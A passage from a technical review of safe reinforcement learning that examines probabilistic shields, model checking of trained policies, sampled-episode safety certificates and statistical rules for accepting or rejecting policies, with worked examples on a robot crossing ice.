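Unshielded PPO learned slightly faster than the shielded agent on most tasks and much faster on Bridge Crossing. However, on Bridge Crossing it settled on a path that is too risky for the bound of 0.01, so learning speed alone is a poor basis for choosing between the two agents. The shielded agent took longer because it had to find the safe path, but it needed no more than 100,000 steps on any task. Its reward approached the maximum of 1 on both Bridge Crossing maps and both colour bomb maps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that the shielded agent stayed safe throughout training on every task.

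PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraint, but the shielded agent clearly outperformed both on every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that the two algorithms converge slowly when the safety limit is very strict. To test this, they relaxed the limit to 0.5 and ran three seeds instead of the usual ten. CPO then reached the best policy on media streaming and the smaller colour bomb map, roughly within the limit but much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on either task. Neither algorithm converged within a million steps on the other tasks in this test. The shielded agent therefore has a large advantage on these tasks, but it also has the transition probabilities that matter for safety, which the other algorithms lack.

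For media streaming, the paper's list of tasks gives a safety bound of 0.001, but its appendix gives PPO-Lagrangian and CPO a cost limit of 0.01. The looser limit should make reward easier to earn, so it doesn't explain the two algorithms' poor reward.

### What the safety curves can resolve

Training on media streaming lasts 25,000 steps, or 625 episodes of 40 steps. A policy whose violation probability equals the bound of 0.001 has a 54 percent chance of completing all 625 episodes without a violation. Even if no violation occurs, the 95 percent upper limit on the violation probability is about 0.0048, nearly five times the bound.

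A single point on the curve is even less precise. PPO collects 2,048 steps between updates, or about 51 episodes. One violation in a batch therefore gives a rate of about 0.02, twenty times the bound. Averaging the corresponding batches from ten seeds reduces the smallest nonzero rate to about 0.002, still twice the bound.

The ten training runs have 6,250 episodes in total. If none of them contained a violation, the upper limit on the violation probability would be about 0.0005, which is below the bound of 0.001. But that limit would apply to the average over ten runs in which the policies kept changing, and the final policy of any one run could still exceed the bound. Testing a final policy at this bound takes 2,995 fresh episodes without a violation, or about 120,000 steps, almost five times as many as one training run.

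The same calculation for the other tasks gives:

| Task | Maximum episode length | Training steps | Full-length episodes | Violation bound | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 40 | 25,000 | 625 | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| Colour bomb, small map | 100 | 25,000 | 250 | 0.05 | 59 |
| Colour bomb, large map | 250 | 100,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 59 |
| Bridge Crossing, both maps | 600 | 200,000 | 333 | 0.01 | 299 |
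| Pacman | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.01 | 299 |

On the grid maps, an episode ends when the agent reaches a final goal, so the real number of episodes can be much higher than the table suggests. Only media streaming has far too little training data for the curve to confirm its bound of 0.001. The claim that the agent stays within that bound has to rest on the mathematical proof behind the shield.

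### A shield that improves during training

The transition probabilities are often unknown. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their method estimates the probabilities during training:

1. The agent trains with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state, and a program counts every transition.
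2. Every 1,000 episodes, the program turns the counts into an interval for each transition probability.
3. PRISM computes a new shield from the worst case within these intervals.
4. The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows those within 0.01 of the safest one.

This rule depends only on the future risk from the current state, not on risks the agent has already taken. An agent can therefore take several risks in one episode that are each acceptable but together exceed 5 percent.

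The experiments compare this adaptive shield with two baselines, an unshielded agent that receives a penalty for violations and an "oracle" whose shield uses the true probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues trained each configuration 100 times. They plot cumulative violations and reward, excluding the penalty, over the course of training. For each final policy, they average the reward over 1,000 episodes and compute the violation probability with PRISM, so that probability has no sampling error from test episodes.

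In the task called gravity, the agent visits a series of checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. In crossroads, it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one. The final policies had these average results:

| Task and agent | Reward | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity, unshielded | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity, oracle shield | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Gravity, adaptive shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |
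| Crossroads, unshielded | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads, adaptive shield | 5.12 | 0.0% |

The unshielded agent has the highest reward in gravity and almost always crashes, even though training penalised it for crashing. The adaptive shield is about as safe as the oracle there but earns less than half the reward because it does not know the probabilities.

These figures are averages over 100 policies, so a violation probability of 3.9 percent could mean that every policy violates the specification in about 4 percent of episodes, or that 96 policies never violate it and the other four almost always do. PRISM computed the probability for each policy, so reporting the highest one would take little extra work.

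Safety is hardest to interpret in the first 1,000 episodes, before the shield's first update. The initial shield contains no data from the environment. Almost every action looks unsafe in the worst case, so the shield mostly applies its fallback rule and picks actions that seem only slightly safer than the rest. After the first update, the reward dropped in the gravity task and two others because the new shield allowed different actions and the agent had to adapt, but the reward recovered over time. A moving average across this update would combine episodes run under two very different shields.

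The agent also ignores the shield when it explores. At each step, it picks a random action with probability 0.05, so the chance that the shield checks every action in a 100-step episode is 0.6 percent. The violation rate in training therefore doesn't measure the shielded policy's violation rate. Restricting exploration to actions that the shield allows reduces risk during training, but it can make the final policy worse. When Brorholt and colleagues did this, the agent missed better routes in gravity and in antlion, a task where it must walk around a predator.

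Over all of training, the adaptive shield had about as many violations as the oracle in most of the five tasks, and the unshielded agent was generally less safe. The main exception was aircraft, where the agent has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. The final policies for this task had a violation probability of 8.3 percent, and the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule because the other plane's behaviour takes a lot of data to learn. Brorholt and colleagues add that the worst-case estimates can keep an agent on a familiar but somewhat risky route, because a safer, unexplored route has wider intervals and so looks more dangerous.

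More frequent updates didn't reliably help. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the violation probability in aircraft rose from 7.0 to 12.9 percent. In gravity it fell from 8.2 to 0.0 percent, but the reward also fell, from 12.92 to −2.32. The agent in gravity can leave early through an exit and receives a small penalty for every step. A negative reward with no crashes therefore probably means it often left without visiting many checkpoints, which is similar to the robot's option of standing still.

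The shield's time horizon had an even larger effect. In crossroads, a shield with a horizon of 75 steps or fewer allowed the dangerous road, and the final policies had the same 40.1 percent violation probability as the unshielded agent. With a horizon of 100 steps, the probability was 0.0 percent. In gravity, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the violation probability from 47.1 to 1.5 percent and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

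## When can a guarantee replace the empirical probability?

The agent on the media streaming task trained for too few episodes to confirm a violation bound of 0.001, so the claim that it met the bound relied on a proof. A proof can support claims that would take millions of episodes to test, and it can cover endless runs, which are impossible to test in full. But every proof depends on assumptions about the environment, and if one of them is false, the real violation probability may be well above the bound.

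A guarantee can come from calculating the satisfaction probability of a finished policy in a known model, restricting the agent so that every policy it could learn is safe, or inferring a bound from sampled episodes.

### Calculating the probability exactly

Exact model checking needs a frozen policy and an environment with known transition probabilities. It first combines the two into a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

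P_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a

Suppose the robot stands at the edge of the ice, and the only other states are *goal* and *fallen*. Its policy is to cross with probability 0.4 and to wait with probability 0.6. Crossing succeeds with probability 0.90 and otherwise ends in a fall. The edge is slippery too, so each step of waiting ends in a fall with probability 0.02. From the edge, the robot therefore moves

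- to the goal with probability 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36,
- to *fallen* with probability 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.052,
- back to the edge with probability 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.588.

Now let x be the probability of satisfying ¬fallen U goal from each state. There is one linear equation per state:

x_goal = 1

x_fallen = 0

x_edge = 0.36 x_goal + 0.052 x_fallen + 0.588 x_edge

The solution is x_edge = 0.36/0.412 ≈ 0.874. This number has no error bar, and it allows for any amount of waiting.

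The equations sometimes have more than one solution. If the edge were safe and the robot always waited, the last equation would be x_edge = x_edge, which any number satisfies. A model checker avoids this by first finding the states from which the robot can never reach the goal and setting their probability to 0. For a specification that needs memory, it pairs each state of the environment with a state of the monitor.

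Gross and Spieker (2024) apply this method to neural networks in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their program starts in the initial state, gets the action probabilities from the network, adds every state that could come next, and repeats this until it finds no new states. Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM, then solves the equations. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the program only uses its outputs.

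On a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway, the chain had 496 states, and the trained agent crossed the road safely with probability 0.7. In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall while dodging falling objects, the chain had 40,960 states. The probability of an eventual collision was 1.0, but it was 0.0 when the program used only the most likely action in each state. This is likely because the sampled policy gives some risky action a small probability at every step, which makes a collision certain over an endless run.

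The number of states limits the method. The calculations for Crazy Climber and for a task with an agent and two moving obstacles each took about 22 minutes on an ordinary computer. The obstacle task had 15,625 states (25³), one for each way to place three objects on 25 cells. A third obstacle would raise the number to 390,625, and at the same time per state, the calculation would take over nine hours. Almost all of the time goes into building the chain rather than solving the equations.

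The method also requires discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory. A robot's x and y position, heading and speed are four continuous quantities, and dividing each into 100 values gives 100 million states. The result would be exact only for this simplified model. A black-and-white image of just 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states, so the method can't handle raw camera input unless very few of those images can occur.

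### How a shield passes on its risk allowance

Exact model checking applies to one policy, but training keeps changing the policy. A probabilistic shield limits what the agent can do so that one proof covers every policy it might learn.

In the 2025 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent carries a safety level q, the risk it is still allowed, and each state s has an upper bound β(s) on its lowest achievable risk. At each step the agent proposes action probabilities and a new level for each state that could come next. The shield enforces two rules:

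1. The probability-weighted average of the new levels is at most q.
2. The new level for each state s′ is at least β(s′), because the agent can't promise less risk than is possible there.

In the yard, suppose the robot has to choose a route and can't change its mind later. Then β is 0.10 on the ice and 0.005 on the long route. With a starting level of 0.01, the robot may cross the ice with probability x only if

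0.10x + 0.005(1 − x) ≤ 0.01

which means that x is at most 1/19. This is the best mixture of routes from earlier.

Induction on n shows that an agent at level q reaches an unsafe state within n steps with probability at most q. For n = 0, the probability is 0 in a safe state. In an unsafe state β = 1, so q = 1 and the claim holds. Suppose the claim holds for n steps. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within n + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of reaching one within n further steps. Each of these probabilities is at most the level the agent assigned to that state, and by the first rule those levels average at most q. The claim therefore holds for every n, and so for infinite runs.

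This argument does not depend on the reward, so the guarantee holds throughout training, even for an untrained network that acts almost at random. However, a bound of 0.01 still allows an average of ten violations in 1,000 training episodes.

The shield must also always leave the agent at least one allowed action. To ensure this, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require that in every safe state, some action leads to next states whose average β is no higher than the current state's β. The agent can then always take that action.

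The usual method for computing β, value iteration, approaches the true risk from below. It starts by assigning zero risk to every state not labelled unsafe, then repeatedly updates each state's risk from those of its neighbours. If the robot at the slippery edge could only wait, it would be certain to fall eventually, but value iteration would give a risk of only 0.18 after ten rounds. A shield based on that number would allow too much risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

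The shield doesn't have to reduce the reward either. If the values of β are exact, the best policy the shield allows is also the best among all policies that meet the bound.

All of this requires knowing the safety dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities that affect safety. In Pacman, for example, the shield needs a model of how the ghost moves but not of where the coins are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this assumption strong. If the ice is wetter than modeled and the real fall probability is 0.20, the approved mixture has a fall probability of (0.20 + 18 × 0.005)/19 ≈ 0.015. The proof is still correct for the modeled yard, but its guarantee doesn't apply to the real one.

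### SC2 and its nested constraints

SC2 (Hamel-De le Court et al., 2026) extends this idea to formulas that contain one probability inside another. It uses continuing PCTL (CPCTL), a language introduced by Ohlmann et al. (2025). CPCTL allows "and", nested probability thresholds and a form of "until" that also holds if its first condition stays true forever, but it excludes "or" and "next".

SC2 tracks a promised probability for each temporal part of the formula P≥q [G P≥0.6 [G ¬unsafe]], because a single safety level isn't enough. The earlier example, in which a gust pushes the robot onto a steep slope with probability 0.2, illustrates this.

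| Position | Probability of never falling | Is it at least 0.6? | Probability that it always stays at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the slope | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| On the rest of the route | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Start | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 | Yes | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |

SC2 would allow this route for q = 0.5 and refuse it for q = 0.9.

The program takes the full MDP as input and first computes which combinations of promises are achievable in each state. A PPO network then outputs action probabilities and promises. If these break a rule, the program mixes them with a known safe output until the result satisfies the rules. PPO samples its outputs at random, so the paper also proves that a random mixture of shielded policies satisfies its promises.

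The experiments use four environments: media streaming, the larger colour bomb grid, Pacman and a smaller 8-by-10 Pacman. Each result is an average over three seeds, or five for the larger Pacman. The plots show the reward during training for q = 0.5 and q = 0.9, but not the satisfaction rate, because the policy satisfies the constraint "by construction". The 2025 shield paper also included a proof, but it plotted safety as well as reward.

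The SC2 plots don't include an unconstrained agent, so they don't show how much the constraint reduces reward. The experiments show that PPO can learn inside the shield and that the method can handle Pacman's 100,000 states. The method's safety claim depends entirely on the proof, the model and the code.

### A guarantee from the first episode, with rough probabilities

An agent can get a guarantee with less knowledge than SC2 requires. In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) consider tasks with a deadline. They assume the agent knows which transitions are possible and which outcome of each action has a probability of at least 1 − ε. They also assume a single step can't take the agent more than one step further from completing the task.

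Suppose that the agent is d steps from completing the task and has k steps left. If it now heads straight for completion, each unintended move costs it at most two steps, the one it wasted and the one it has to make up. It therefore finishes in time if at most (k − d)/2 moves go wrong. The probability of this is at least

Σ (k choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(k−i), summed over whole numbers i from 0 to (k − d)/2

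With ε = 0.1 and ten steps left, this probability is 0.930 from six steps away, 0.736 from eight and 0.349 from ten. Before each step, the algorithm removes every action that could lead to a state where the probability is below the required level. If no action remains, the agent takes the shortest path to completion.

In the main experiment, a simulated drone had to pick up a package, deliver it and return to base within 62 steps. It could earn rewards on the way by flying over areas that needed monitoring. The required success probability was 0.7. The drone succeeded in 341,060 of 400,000 training episodes, or 85.3 percent. Ordinary Q-learning, rewarded only for completing the task, succeeded in 35.8 percent because it failed so often early in training.

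Aksaray and colleagues also varied the assumed value of ε, whose true value was 0.1. With a required probability of 0.7, raising the assumed value from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the success rate from 83.9 to 99.0 percent but reduced the average reward late in training from 193.9 to 130.6. The observed success rate shows that the agent had become far more cautious than required.

The proof groups episodes by whether the last actions were free choices or forced ones. There seems to be a gap in its claim that each group has at least the required success probability, because an episode's group depends partly on how well the episode went. An agent that has completed the task early is free to choose its last actions, so the groups with forced endings contain most of the failures.

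A small example shows that the bound itself can fail. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.805. A step towards the goal succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot one step back, while standing still and stepping away always succeed. The algorithm lets the robot wait two steps from the goal until four time steps are left, then forces it to move towards the goal.

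If the forced step succeeds, the robot is one step from the goal with three steps left. The algorithm now lets it step away again, because it could still succeed with probability 0.9² = 0.81. If the forced step fails, the robot needs three successful steps in a row, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. So a policy that steps away whenever the algorithm allows it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.729 ≈ 0.802, just below the requirement.

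This shortfall is tiny, and the drone's success rate was above the requirement in every reported setting, but a reader who relied on the theorem alone would not know that.

### Certificates from sampled episodes

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, need only a simulator and a controller that is already safe. Their task is to drive a small robot to a goal. If it is about to come within 0.4 metres of a moving obstacle, it must evade in a prescribed direction. The procedure has three steps:

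1. Add random disturbances to the safe controller's commands and test whether it still satisfies the specification. Widen the range of disturbances until a test fails, and keep the widest range that passed.
2. Train an agent to choose the disturbances within that range, with a reward only for getting to the goal faster.
3. Test the trained agent on new episodes.

The last step is necessary because a trained agent doesn't choose disturbances at random. In the experiment, after training, it tended to choose ones near the edge of the range, which random sampling would rarely produce several times in a row.

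Each test uses 50 episodes. An episode scores −1 if it violates the specification, and otherwise its score is positive and higher for faster progress. If r is the lowest of N scores, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at least a fraction 1 − ε of all episodes would score r or more. For N = 50 and ε = 0.05, the confidence is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.923. The trained agent's lowest score was 0.221, so none of its 50 episodes violated the specification. The certificate is that, with confidence of about 0.923, the agent satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.95.

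This is the earlier calculation for tests without violations, with scores added. It doesn't replace the empirical rate, because it is itself an empirical rate, 50 out of 50, with a confidence bound. Nine more episodes without violations would have raised the confidence to 95 percent.

The gain in performance is less certain. Over 200 episodes each, the trained agent's mean score was 0.78 and the original controller's was 0.76. If the two batches were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so the difference could be due to chance. The permitted disturbances were also very small, at most 0.002 metres per second in speed.

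Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, offer a bound for a new policy before anybody runs it. They start from a base policy that they have tested thoroughly. If the new policy never makes any action more than α times as likely as the base policy does, then a run with T actions is at most α^T times as likely as before, because the environment's own probabilities haven't changed. Adding up all the runs that violate the specification gives

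violation probability of the new policy ≤ ε_base × α^T

where ε_base is an upper bound for the base policy. During training, the program replaces each action distribution that the network proposes with the closest one that respects the limit α.

In the yard, the mixed policy crosses the ice once in 19 trips and has a fall probability of 0.01. With α = 2, a new policy could cross twice in 19 trips. The bound on its fall probability is 0.02, while the real value is 0.015. The bound is fairly tight here because the robot makes only one choice per trip.

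The bound becomes much looser in longer episodes. Cloete and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. To keep T small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and limited episodes to 21 steps. About 10,000 test episodes gave ε_base = 0.009. With α = 1.12 the bound is about 0.10, and with α = 1.25 it is close to 1 and guarantees almost nothing. With 100 steps per episode, α would have to stay below about 1.024 to keep the bound at 0.10.

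The measured behaviour was much better than the bound guaranteed. For α up to 1.25, upper confidence limits from 1,000 test episodes stayed near 0.025. For a policy trained under the ratio limit, the upper confidence limit was still 0.025 at α = 100, where the formula gives a number far too large to be a useful bound. That policy reached the goal in 12.0 steps on average, compared with 14.0 for the base policy. At α = 1.12, where the bound is still informative, the average was 13.7. Relying on the proof therefore allows a speed-up of about 2 percent, compared with 14 percent when relying on the test episodes.

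A second policy, trained without regard to the hazard and restricted only afterwards, was even faster at α = 100, averaging 11.3 steps, but its violation rate rose sharply. The bound depends only on α, so it is the same for both policies, and only the test episodes could show that one was much safer.

### Should papers report a rate that is already proved?

The best argument for omitting the satisfaction rate, as SC2 does, is that the proof is stronger evidence. The proof covers every policy during training, while a plotted rate averages over changing policies and is often too imprecise to show whether the bound is met. Estimating the rate directly for SC2's nested formula would also require many restarts from every visited state.

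A partial check would take almost no extra work, though. An episode that enters an unsafe state always violates the inner requirement, so with q = 0.9 at most 10 percent of episodes may enter one. With q = 0.5 the limit is 40 percent, because the starting state must have a safety probability of at least 0.6. Anyone who logs unsafe states could compare the observed fraction of such episodes with these limits, without any restarts.

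Such a check can catch coding errors, like a wrong label or a shield that isn't connected to the agent. Suppose the proof guarantees a fall probability of at most 0.01, but an error lets the robot cross the ice on every trip. The robot would then have an 89 percent chance of falling at least three times in 50 trips, compared with at most 1.4 percent with a working shield. Smaller increases in the fall probability take many more trips to detect. If wet ice raises it from 0.01 to 0.015, a test needs roughly 3,700 trips to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference.

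The episodes also have to come from the real system to reveal a mistake in the model. SC2 simulates its training episodes with the same MDP that it uses to compute the shield, so a high violation rate there would reveal only a bug in the program. If the environment can change after deployment, violations have to be counted after deployment too.

None of these papers reports a proved shield that failed because of a wrong model or a bug, so this part of the case for measuring rests on argument. There is direct evidence, however, that measured rates show how cautious a guarantee is:

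| Method | Violation probability that the guarantee allows | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues | 0.05, with 92.3 percent confidence | No violations in 50 episodes |
| Cloete and colleagues, α = 1.12 | 0.10 | Upper limit of about 0.025 from 1,000 episodes |
| Cloete and colleagues, α = 1.25 | About 1 | Upper limit of about 0.025 from 1,000 episodes |
| Aksaray and colleagues, main experiment | 0.30 | 0.147 in 400,000 episodes |

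An owner who sees only the middle column might reject a policy that is safe enough, or not realise that a looser setting would earn more reward. So the case for publishing the rate seems stronger, at least when the episodes already exist. The paper should say that the rate is only a check on the model and the code.

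## How are the two metrics combined to accept or reject a policy?

An owner who knows the return and satisfaction probability of several policies must still choose one or reject them all. A threshold rule rejects policies below a minimum satisfaction probability and picks the one with the highest return from the rest. A Pareto front keeps every policy unless another is at least as good on both metrics and better on one, then leaves the choice to a person. A weighted score multiplies each metric by a weight, adds the results, and picks the policy with the highest total.

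### Thresholds, fronts and weighted scores

The threshold rule is the constrained problem from earlier, and with a threshold of 0.99 it selects the long route. Under this rule, no amount of return can make up for a satisfaction probability of 0.989, and extra safety above 0.99 has no value. Suppose another route had a return of 0.460 and a satisfaction probability of 0.9999. The rule would still select the long route, which has 0.001 more return but fifty times as many falls.

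A learner that follows this rule tends to use up the risk the threshold allows. Belzner and Wirsing's training method gives return no weight until confidence that the policy meets the required probability reaches 98 percent, then gives it more weight as confidence grows. In one task, an agent had to follow a moving particle without coming too close too often. The required probability of satisfying the specification was 0.85, and the trained agents ended up just above it.

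Someone also has to know the right threshold in advance, which *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) calls the major limitation of constrained problems.

The Pareto front needs no threshold. It contains every policy that no other policy beats, where one policy beats another if it is at least as good on both metrics and better on one. The front therefore excludes the 19-step route, which is as safe as the long route but slower. It assumes only that more of each metric is better, so it can't be used to choose among the remaining policies, which include the short route, the long route and standing still. The front is most useful before anyone has set a threshold, because it shows how much return is lost by making a policy safer. In the yard, raising the satisfaction probability from 0.90 to 0.995 lowers the return by 0.235.

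A policy on the Pareto front isn't necessarily good. A route with a return of 0.50 and a satisfaction probability of 0.91 would be on the front, because neither the short nor the long route beats it on both metrics. But a robot that takes the short route on three trips in four and the long route otherwise does beat it on both, with a return of 0.638 and a satisfaction probability of 0.924. When the values are measured, chance also affects which policies appear on the front. If twenty identical policies are each tested once, only the luckiest few will appear on it.

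With a weighted score, a given gain in return always makes up for the same loss in satisfaction probability. If the score is the return plus the satisfaction probability, the short route gets 1.596, the long route 1.456 and standing still 1, so the robot crosses the ice. The long route scores highest if the satisfaction probability has a weight between about 2.5 and 92. These limits depend on the units of the reward, and finding a good weight is as hard as finding a good penalty for falling.

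More elaborate scores can also favour unsafe policies. *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Sauer, 2025) uses a single score to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. In its version of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, an episode ends with a cost of 1 at the first unsafe event, so the mean cost equals the violation probability. If the mean cost is within the limit of 0.394, the score is essentially the return. Above the limit, the score is the return minus the excess cost, with a positive return first multiplied by the limit divided by the mean cost.

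An agent with a return of 10 and a violation probability exactly at the limit scores 10. An agent with a return of 25 and a violation probability of 0.788, twice the limit, scores 25/2 − 0.394 ≈ 12.1, so it ranks higher despite exceeding the limit. Sauer used the score only for tuning and planned separate, longer runs for the evaluation, which limits the harm from a bad ranking.

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give each episode 1 point for safety, 1/2 for reaching the target and up to 1/4 for comfort. A safe episode always scores higher than an unsafe one, since it scores at least 1 and an unsafe episode scores at most 0.75. A score of 1.5 or more means the episode was safe and reached the target. But the paper plots average scores against a line at 1.5, which an average can reach even if some episodes are unsafe. For example,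 six episodes that score 1.75 and one unsafe episode that scores 0 average exactly 1.5.

Satija and colleagues show how much the weights can matter, using hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They scored treatment policies on survival and on how often they chose treatments that doctors had rarely used. A policy trained only for survival raised the estimated survival return from the doctors' 64.8 to 97.7, but it also raised the rare-treatment penalty from 13.6 to 27.6. A policy trained with equal weights did better than the doctors on both measures, at 87.2 and 2.4. They call this a rare case and say that such weights are generally difficult to find. All of these figures are estimates from old records, and no patients were treated with the new policies.

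For a safety requirement, I think the threshold rule is the best default because it makes the acceptable risk explicit. The owner can use a plot of the front to choose the threshold, as long as they do so before the final test.

### A verdict with three outcomes

The evaluator has only an estimate of the satisfaction probability, so the threshold rule needs confidence bounds. With a threshold of 0.99, it becomes:

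- Accept the policy if the lower bound is at least 0.99.
- Reject the policy if the upper bound is below 0.99.
- Otherwise, report "undecided" and collect more episodes according to a plan written before the test.

An undecided policy may be safe, but the owner doesn't yet have enough evidence to use it.

For the yard, the evaluator can use the earlier plan of checking after 1,000 trips and, if necessary, again after 2,000, with a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval each time. The 5 percent limit then applies to wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances. If the second interval is also inconclusive, the verdict is "undecided".

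| Route | Falls | Trips | 95 percent interval for never falling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 1,000 | 0.880 to 0.918 | Reject |
| Long | 5 | 1,000 | 0.988 to 0.998 | Undecided |
| Long | 10 | 2,000 | 0.991 to 0.998 | Accept |

The evaluator can work out the limits in advance. After 1,000 trips, the evaluator accepts a route with at most 3 falls and rejects one with 18 or more. After 2,000 trips, the limits are 11 and 30. The long route has about a 71 percent chance of being accepted, and will otherwise almost certainly remain undecided. To make an undecided result less likely, the evaluator could plan a third check from the beginning and give each check a smaller share of the 5 percent.

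In their experiments, Belzner and Wirsing's checking procedure stops after at most 1,000 episodes, so it can end without accepting or rejecting the policy. In that case, their plots show the confidence reached by then.

### The best of twenty checkpoints

Testing many checkpoints and keeping the best makes it easier for an unsafe policy to pass by luck, as the earlier example of 20 versions showed. It also inflates the published estimates. Suppose each of 20 checkpoints has a true satisfaction probability of 0.90, and the evaluator tests each one on 50 separate episodes. The best of the 20 results will be about 0.97 on average. Publishing that result would imply a violation rate of 0.03 for a policy whose true rate is 0.10. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured return inflates the return estimate in the same way.

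Choosing a checkpoint from the training curve has a different problem, because that curve may not peak when evaluation performance does. Gros and colleagues found that the two peaks came at very different times on two tasks, a racetrack and a grid with hazards. The checkpoint from the training peak performed substantially worse in evaluation than the best checkpoint. Part of that gap may be luck, since the evaluation peak is also the best of many noisy results.

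The remedy is to use separate episodes for selection and for testing:

1. Estimate both metrics for every checkpoint from a batch of selection episodes.
2. Choose the checkpoint with the highest return among those whose satisfaction rate is comfortably above the threshold.
3. Freeze it, run new episodes and apply the three-way verdict.
4. Publish the estimates from the new episodes only.

Selection can use few episodes, because an error at that stage may lead to a worse choice but doesn't bias the final test. The margin in step 2 matters because a checkpoint that barely meets the threshold will usually remain undecided. If the chosen checkpoint fails, the evaluator can test the runner-up, but the second test is another chance to accept an unsafe policy, so it needs its own share of the 5 percent. The same applies to an owner who trains five seeds and wants to use the best one.

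### Testing a new policy on old episodes

Even the final test can be too dangerous if it means running an untested policy on patients or in a real yard. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe a test that uses only episodes from older policies:

1. Put one fifth of the old episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy that has a high predicted return and is likely to pass the test.
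3. Estimate the candidate's expected return from the test set, and compute a lower confidence bound.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least as high as a required return chosen by the user. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The separate test set avoids selection bias. If each test has an error probability of δ and the program tests two candidates on the same data, the chance of accepting a bad one could be as high as 2δ.

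Step 3 uses importance sampling, which weights past data by how much more or less likely the candidate is than the old policy to choose the same actions. If the old policy took each route half the time and the candidate always takes the long route, each old trip on the long route counts double and each old trip on the short route counts as 0.

The same calculation works for the satisfaction probability, with the verdict of 1 or 0 in place of the return. The estimate has the correct average of 0.995, but each trip scores either 0 or 2, so it takes about 200 times as many trips to get the same precision as running the candidate directly.

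Thomas and colleagues tried three lower bounds. One, from their earlier paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), is valid for any distribution of returns but very conservative. The others use Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which need less data but can have an error probability above δ. In a task where a car must drive out of a valley, the conservative bound led to an improved policy with 900 episodes, while the bootstrap could do so with as few as 50. At δ = 0.05, fewer than 0.6 percent of the approvals in this task were wrong with any of the bounds, and the other two tasks had no errors.

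The method can also run repeatedly, with each approved policy collecting data for the next. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. For ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.50 instead of 0.10.

The guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change, so episodes from a dry summer can't show that a policy is safe on winter ice. It also covers only the expected return, so a policy that passes may violate the specification more often than the old one unless the evaluator also tests the satisfaction probability.

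### Extending the test to safety constraints

Satija and colleagues extend the method to several objectives. A new policy must be at least as good as the old one on every objective, up to a small tolerance. The user's weights only rank the policies that meet this requirement. With d objectives, one version of the method tests each at an error probability of δ/d, so the total error probability is at most δ. Another version works in environments with a finite number of states and stays close to the old policy where data is scarce.

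Both versions were tested on 100 random grids where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid pits. A test counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the old one on either objective. With δ = 0.1, both versions failed less than 10 percent of the time in the main comparison, whether they had 10 episodes of data or 2,000. A method that maximised only the weighted score had a high failure rate at every data size.

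Requiring a new policy to be no worse than the old one is a weak requirement if the old policy was dangerous. If the old policy always sent the robot along the short route, a new policy with a fall probability of 0.10 could pass. Satija and colleagues note that their approach can also handle a fixed limit, though it may then find no solution.

Berducci and Grosu apply the test to constrained MDPs. They assign a cost of 1 to a violation and accept a new policy if the upper confidence bound on its expected discounted cost is no higher than the old policy's estimated cost or another chosen limit. For k safety requirements, they give each an error probability of δ/k.

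If a candidate fails, the algorithm trains it further and tests it again on the same test set, up to L times. The proof accounts for the k requirements but not for the L attempts. With δ = 0.05 and ten attempts, adding up the error probabilities only guarantees that the overall probability of error is at most 0.50.

The upper bound, which comes from a t-test, can also fail completely when violations are rare. Suppose the old robot crosses the ice once in 19 trips, so its fall probability is 0.01. There is a 37 percent chance that 100 test trips include no fall. In that case, every trip has a cost of 0, whatever its importance weight, so the estimated cost of any candidate is 0 with no spread. The upper bound is then also 0, and the test would accept even a robot that always crosses the ice.

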